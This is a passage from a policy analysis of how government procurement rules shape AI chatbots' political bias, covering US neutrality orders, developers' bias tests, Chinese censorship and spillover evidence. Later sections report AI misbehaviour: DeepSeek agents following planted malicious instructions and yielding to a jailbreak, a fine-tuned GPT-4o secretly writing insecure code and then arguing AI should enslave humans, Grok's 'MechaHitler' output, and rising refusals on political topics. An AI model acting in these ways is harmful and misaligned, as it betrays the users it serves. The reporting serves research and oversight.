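Let R be the vendor's profit from the government contract before the cost of meeting a new requirement. Let C be the cost of a separate government version. Let L be the net loss from applying the requirement to all customers, including engineering costs and lost profit from customers who leave. The vendor gives up the sale if R is smaller than both C and L. Otherwise it takes the cheaper option, which is a separate version if C is smaller and a change to the general model if L is smaller.

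Take a contract that earns the vendor $250 million a year. The figures in the table are invented, in millions of dollars a year.

| Requirement | C | L | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invent fewer facts | 20 | 5 | Change the general model |
| Refuse more chemistry questions | 20 | 100 | Build a separate version |
| Retrain from scratch on approved texts only | 300 | 400 | Give up the sale |
| Treat both parties' supporters alike | 1 | −10 | Change the general model |

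In the last row, L is negative because the change attracts more business than it loses. The developer would make that change even without a government contract, so the purchasing rule does not cause it.

C depends on how the vendor separates the two versions. The cheapest option is usually a different system prompt, which only has to be written and tested. A filter that screens requests and answers costs more but leaves the underlying model unchanged. A fine-tuned copy, which the developer trains further on extra examples, costs the most. The developer has to repeat the training and tests whenever it replaces the original model.

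Even cheap methods seem to change a model's political slant. According to the Hoover Institution, Americans who compared models' answers saw less slant when the models had simply been told to be neutral. The Manhattan Institute's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) reports that fairly cheap fine-tuning can move a model to the left, the right or the center.

xAI has already sold two versions of Grok with different politics. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time. The prompts for the public chatbot on X pushed many answers to the right. A version for businesses, which ran without those prompts, gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini.

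US rules make C smaller still, because vendors can largely comply by supplying documents and configuring the model. If a government version needs only a new system prompt and costs $1 million, the vendor will change its general model only if that would cost less than $1 million. Suppose a company with $67 billion in annual revenue keeps half of it as profit. Losing customers who provide 0.003% of its revenue would cost it $1 million in profit. A rule that private customers dislike even slightly would therefore stay in the government version, so federal purchasing rules are unlikely to rewrite everyone's chatbot or make it safer.

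The calculation could be misleading if officials judge a vendor by its public product. A president annoyed by a screenshot of a ChatGPT answer won't care that agencies use a different version, so the vendor may change the general model to avoid a ban like the one Anthropic faced.

### The developers' own tests

In the months after the July 2025 order on "woke AI", two large developers published tests of political bias.

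OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to emotionally charged conservative wording. A second model grades the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political anger
- stating political opinions as the model's own
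- covering only one side
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason.

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones, whose worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. All the models did well on neutral questions and worse on charged ones. Their answers were less balanced on charged liberal prompts than on charged conservative ones.

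OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed any sign of political bias. That percentage is of all answers, and most people ask ChatGPT about things other than politics. If one answer in 100 concerned politics, up to 1% of political answers could show bias under the same estimate.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of prompts, as does the method OMB later mentioned in its guidance. Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers in each pair were equally helpful, detailed and well supported.

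| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with its system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

The top four are too close to rank. GPT-5 may have scored lower partly because it had no system prompt. Anthropic found that such prompts can noticeably change the results.

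A developer that grades its rivals with its own model has a conflict of interest. Anthropic checked for this by having GPT-5 grade some of the answers, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed only 85% of the time. Anthropic also released its prompts and grading instructions. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* points out that OpenAI gave outsiders no way to repeat its test.

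Neither test measures truthfulness well. A model that invented equally persuasive statistics for both sides could get a high score for even-handedness.

Other developers have published less. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left and that it wanted to remove bias from its own. According to Meta's figures, reported by interest.co.nz, the new model refused 2% of questions on debated topics, down from 7%, and showed a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3. Llama 4 came last in Anthropic's test. The two companies measured different things, so buyers have good reason not to accept a vendor's own choice of test.

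According to *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026), Google restricted what Gemini would say about the 2024 elections in the United States and India, and more recently has had it present both sides. xAI says Grok is committed to "political neutrality", but changes to Grok's prompts often came after xAI's owner, Elon Musk, complained that particular answers were too progressive.

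### How much credit does the order deserve?

The press covered both sets of results as news about the order, although most of the work had started before it. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) discussed OpenAI's findings alongside the order, and Fortune (2025) presented Anthropic's as a response to the administration's intensifying campaign.

Since early 2024, Anthropic had trained its models to have traits such as discussing politics "as objectively and fairly as possible", and since February 2025 it had reported on political bias in each new model. Eight days before the president signed the order, OpenAI announced in *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) that it was developing new bias tests after months of meetings with users and civil society groups.

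User demand could explain some of this work. In a study by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, Americans preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party's position. If paying customers share that preference, L is negative and developers should pursue neutrality for commercial reasons. But Brookings cites other research in which users preferred models that shared their beliefs.

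Companies that acted before the purchasing order may still have had political motives. Experts quoted in Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) thought Meta's April statement on AI bias was meant more to please the right than to make its model neutral. The order was still three months away, so Meta was probably thinking about regulation and its general relations with the new administration.

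The order may have affected what developers published and when. Agencies can now ask vendors for the methods and results of their bias tests, so a company that has already published them has a document ready to send. Unless the models changed too, the order would have affected only paperwork.

### Have models moved to the right?

Some models have moved to the right, but the shift can't be credited to the order because it began several versions earlier. *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically* (Hedrih, March 2025) described research that found newer versions of ChatGPT further to the right than older ones, though still on the libertarian left. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to GPT-5.2 and found that newer versions again appeared less left-leaning across 4,000 answers.

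*Changing Tunes* tracked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks, using 200 questions about real changes in regulation. The models mostly stayed neutral but drifted slightly to the right, often around new releases. They also hedged more over time. Developers might have intended the drift, or it might be a side effect of other training.

Brookings gave five mainstream chatbots a popular quiz that places people on economic and social scales, then compared the answers with results from 2024, using the same wording. It found no meaningful shift to the right, except in Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had become much less willing to answer such quizzes. Refusing would keep a model out of political trouble without making its other answers more balanced.

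The order can't explain Grok's shift, because xAI's updates had already moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the Times' questions, particularly those about government and the economy, by July 11, 2025, 12 days before the president signed the order. Grok also scored on the left, as an "establishment liberal", in the second quiz Brookings gave it.

Nearly a year after the order, some popular models still leaned left by at least one measure. In a Washington Post test reported in June 2026, 80% of the answers from OpenAI's model contained only left-leaning arguments, while Google's model gave both sides more than 90% of the time (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). In May 2025, Americans had likewise rated Gemini the most neutral and OpenAI's models the most slanted (Polarization Research Lab, 2025, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American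 partisans view LLMs*).

The Post's figures depend heavily on how it asked its questions. It limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second view. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, published on LessWrong, repeated the test with fewer restrictions. The last step of that repeat test also dropped questions without a real partisan divide, such as whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources.

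| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| As published by the Post | 80% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt, real partisan questions only | 15.8% | 0% |

Even under the most favorable conditions, 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers were still at least slightly left of center on a stricter scale, though most of these leaned only mildly. For Claude, 81.1% of answers were even-handed.

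Academic tests are just as sensitive. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, ran a political quiz on eight open-weight models in 300 configurations and found that the phrasing of instructions, the language and the answer format strongly influenced a model's measured political position. Studies also disagree about Grok. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), it was the most conservative of eight models, although its slight lean to the right was not statistically significant. *AI's Political Architecture*, which presents research from Dartmouth and Stanford, reports that Americans rated it the most left-wing.

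A convincing test of the order would ask the same questions of dated versions of many models, including some from developers that sell nothing to the US government. Suppose American vendors' models moved from 30 points left of center to 24 in the year after the order, while the other developers' models moved from 30 to 26. Four of the vendors' six points would then probably come from something affecting the whole industry, and about two from the order and other pressure from Washington.

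Researchers can't collect the missing data later, because a chatbot's past answers are lost unless someone saved them. Metaxa and Engler therefore want permanent monitoring, and they run a system that asks models questions on hundreds of topics every week. In September 2025, while Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion medication, the system detected what looked like a temporary rise in GPT-5's refusals to discuss abortion, which an annual test would have missed.

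Based on current evidence, the order has probably changed what companies say about their models more than it has changed the models. Its effect could still grow, since OMB's detailed guidance is only a year old and developers take months to train a new model.

### What police contracts did for Chinese software firms

There is better evidence of spillover from Chinese purchases of facial recognition, an older kind of AI. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman asked whether companies that worked for the police later released more commercial software.

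Facial recognition needs huge numbers of pictures of faces, and Chinese police have them. A company that wins a police contract may get access to video from street cameras. It can train an algorithm on the video for the police, then use that algorithm in a product for shops. But engineers busy with police work can't build products for shops, so the contract could also reduce commercial output.

The researchers identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms and matched them with almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They also collected the firms' official software registrations and used a machine-learning model to sort products by intended customer.

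Firms that win police contracts tend to be stronger to begin with, so a simple comparison with other firms would mislead. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared firms that won "data-rich" contracts, in areas with more surveillance cameras per person than the median, with firms that won "data-scarce" contracts, in areas with fewer. They measured how much the output of firms in each group grew after their first contract.

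Three years later, by the study's estimates, firms with data-scarce contracts had released about 5.8 more commercial products than before, and firms with data-rich contracts about 7.7 more. The difference of 1.9 products equals 20.2% of what these firms had produced before their contracts. Output of government software also rose, by 2.9 more products in the data-rich group than in the data-scarce group, so the police work did not crowd out the commercial work.

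The two groups showed no significant difference in trend before their contracts, which supports the claim that the contracts caused the gap. The result also held under different definitions of a data-rich contract and with controls for the firms' age, funding and earlier output. The sorting of products by customer is a weaker point, because the software that did it had a median accuracy of 72%.

This is strong evidence that government purchases can change what a company sells to everyone. But the police gave these firms something useful, while a rule on model behavior requires companies to do something. In the terms used above, the firms faced no loss L from reusing what they had learned. The study also counts products without examining whether they were more accurate, fairer or safer.

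A language model developer might benefit in the same way from millions of corrected benefit letters. GSA's March 2026 draft clause would have barred vendors from using government data to train models for other customers. There are good privacy reasons for such a ban, but it would prevent the kind of spillover best supported by evidence.

### Censorship that travels with the model

Chinese political requirements reach people outside China. In September 2025, CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the V3.1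 model did this in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports an even larger difference between languages in a model from another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI. The model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English, and it showed very little censorship in Spanish and Arabic. Moonshot may have concentrated its political training on Chinese, or the Chinese texts it trained on may already have been more one-sided. A city in Spain that uses the model for parking questions would rarely notice this, but an office that serves Chinese-speaking immigrants might.

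CAISI is not a neutral observer, since the White House told it to evaluate Chinese models and the commerce secretary announced the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". But independent work has reached similar conclusions. Metaxa and Engler cite research in which models such as DeepSeek refused about a third of questions on topics sensitive in China.

China's filing requirement applies to services offered to the public, so DeepSeek would face the same tests even if no Chinese government office ever bought a model. The guidelines for government offices only add another reason to pass them.

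DeepSeek's open weights explain why the effects reach foreign users. DeepSeek loses no license fee when a foreign user dislikes an evasive answer about Taiwan, so L is close to zero for foreign downloads. C is larger, because a separate uncensored version would cost DeepSeek money and could cause trouble at home. A developer that earned most of its income from foreign subscribers would have a stronger reason to make separate versions.

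CAISI also found serious security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. DeepSeek may have done less to make its models resist attacks, which matter little in a filing test made up of ordinary questions, so these results don't show that political training caused the weaknesses.

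### Can political training damage other behavior?

In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 was more likely to write insecure code when a request mentioned Tibet, though the location is irrelevant to how secure code is written. Serious security flaws appeared in 19% of the programs when the request had no political content, and in about 27% when it said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

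CrowdStrike thought DeepSeek probably hadn't deliberately taught the model to write bad code for Tibetans. It suggested that political training might have given the model negative associations with certain words, which affected its work in general. CrowdStrike didn't show this directly, and the model it tested was ten months old.

Other experiments show that narrow training can have broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which it gave users insecure code without telling them. The examples contained nothing about politics or violence. Afterwards, the model gave harmful answers to about 20% of unrelated test questions and sometimes argued that AI should enslave humans. In a control experiment, the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The code was just as insecure, but the model trained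 on it did not give such answers.

The control experiment suggests that the model learned to play something like a character who secretly harms the people it works for. How far this applies to political training probably depends on what the examples teach. Training a model to help both parties' supporters equally well doesn't teach it to harm anyone, so the US neutrality principle, applied as written, seems fairly safe. Training it to mislead users about a massacre is closer to training it on insecure code, because the model learns to hide something from the person asking. Training it to decline such questions openly may be less risky than training it to give false answers, but CrowdStrike's result can't distinguish the effects of the two.

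Political adjustments have gone wrong in American models as well. In July 2025, after xAI told Grok to be "politically incorrect", the chatbot praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The company apologized and temporarily withdrew the instruction, which it could do within days because the instruction was in the system prompt. Repairing a fine-tuned model would have taken longer.

Gab, a right-wing social network, fine-tuned a model called Arya to be conservative. Brookings found that Arya answered almost every quiz question as intended, but gave inconsistent answers to 42.5% of the questions when researchers repeated them. It also scrambled simple phrases, turning "Strongly agree" into "agreeStrongly". Poor engineering could explain these faults as easily as the political content could. In a later test by the Post, Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times more often than right-leaning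 ones, so even the intended change may have been shallow.

Safety training can also shift a model's politics as a side effect. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that closed models were more culturally progressive than open-weight ones, and described safety training as a plausible cause. Metaxa and Engler cite research in which training models to be more truthful made them lean left. If these links are real, a developer that pushes hard against a left-leaning slant could weaken some of the honesty or caution it had trained into the model.

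Chatterjee's results give reason to doubt that this always happens. Giving models a political role changed how they performed on other tasks, but the effects varied by task and dataset and didn't follow simply from the role's politics.

To find out what political training does by itself, researchers could start with two identical copies of an open-weight model. They would train one on the kinds of answers that the Chinese filing tests reward and the other on the same number of harmless answers, then compare the two on coding, factual questions and requests for dangerous help. Comparing DeepSeek with GPT-5 can't isolate the effect of political training, because the models also differ in data, size, training methods and budgets.

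An agency can do a smaller version of this when a vendor offers it a specially configured model. It can run its own test cases, including questions unrelated to politics, on both the ordinary version and the government version. If the government version gets more benefit rules wrong, the changes meant to make it neutral have also made it less accurate.
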